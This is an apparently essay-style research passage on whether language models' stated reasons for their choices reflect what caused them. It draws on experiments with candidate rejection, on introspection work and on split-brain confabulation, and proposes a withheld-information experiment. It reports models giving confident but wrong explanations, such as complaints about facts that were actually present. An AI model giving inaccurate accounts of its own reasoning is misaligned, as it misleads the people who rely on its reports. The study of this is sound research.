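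A model's stated reason can still have some connection with its choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which said it rejected a film because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not change the choice.

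Results across many questions were mixed. With three small models and four candidates, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two additions changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not statistically reliable with three other models or with six candidates.

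The clearest effect came from adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile. In the version with six candidates, the model was more likely to choose a candidate after Rastogi added such a sentence if it had criticised that candidate than if it had not mentioned them. A complaint may therefore indicate which candidate was a close rival better than it indicates why the model rejected that candidate. About 32% of specific complaints were also wrong, because the profile contained the fact that the model had described as missing.

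Experiments on introspection test more directly whether a model can report its internal activity. In work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which Wu cites, researchers planted a concept in a model's activity without mentioning it in the text. The best models detected it only 20% of the time. If models seldom report concepts that nobody planted, even this low rate would mean that some information about internal activity can reach their answers, but not that they can explain an ordinary choice, which requires knowing what the activity caused as well as what it contained.

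### An interpreter without the other hemisphere?

Smith and colleagues base their comparison on damage to the right hemisphere. They write that the left hemisphere then dominates and is literal and overly optimistic. They liken language models to this left hemisphere because the models may confidently produce false information. They propose that a human who checks a model's output in medicine can supply context and judgement, as the right hemisphere does.

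Split-brain patients fit this picture poorly. Marinsek and Gazzaniga stress that these patients converse normally, remember events from before their surgery and often hold jobs. Their known confabulations mostly concern actions that the right hemisphere initiated. Disconnecting the left hemisphere therefore doesn't make a person's speech generally unreliable, and it gives no reason to expect a disconnected speaker to invent facts such as a police officer in a murder appeal.

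The metaphor also suggests the wrong remedy. The claw patient needed to know about the snow scene, not to have more empathy or a broader view of life. Similarly, a clerk with the transcript could have caught the invented testimony in the New Mexico brief by searching for the names, while a reviewer with excellent judgement but no transcript could easily have missed it.

Smith and colleagues also expect developers to combine several specialised models in a structure like the brain's connected regions. Such a structure can create the problem it is meant to solve, as when Fukui's teams of agents missed contradictions that a single model caught. This was perhaps because no one agent had read both conflicting clauses.

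Unlike a split-brain patient, a single model has no severed connections. The same network adds 36 and 59 and later writes the explanation, and its attention components can draw on activity from earlier in the conversation. Some information about the addition may therefore be available when Haiku describes carrying the 1. If the gap exists because the model learned two skills separately, training might close it, as it partly did for Izawa and colleagues' quantized models. Practice would not restore a patient's severed fibres, although patients may learn to pass signals by other routes.

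Models have no general disconnection between how they produce an answer and how they explain it, so each claim of a gap between the two needs its own evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found a gap when a model did addition, but not when it computed the square root of 0.64. Shkolnikov found one when a choice came from a random draw, but not when the reason for the choice was already in the text.

Researchers could also imitate the severed connection between the hemispheres by withholding information from a model. One copy of the model would read a description of a snow scene and choose a card. A second copy would see the cards, a description of a chicken claw and the choice of the shovel, labelled as its own, but not the snow scene. A user would then ask it why it chose the shovel. A third copy would receive the same conversation with the snow scene included. If missing information causes the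 inventions, the second copy should mention the chicken shed and the third should mention the snow. Telling the second copy that it may answer "I don't know" would show how much of the invention came from the missing information rather than from being asked for a reason.
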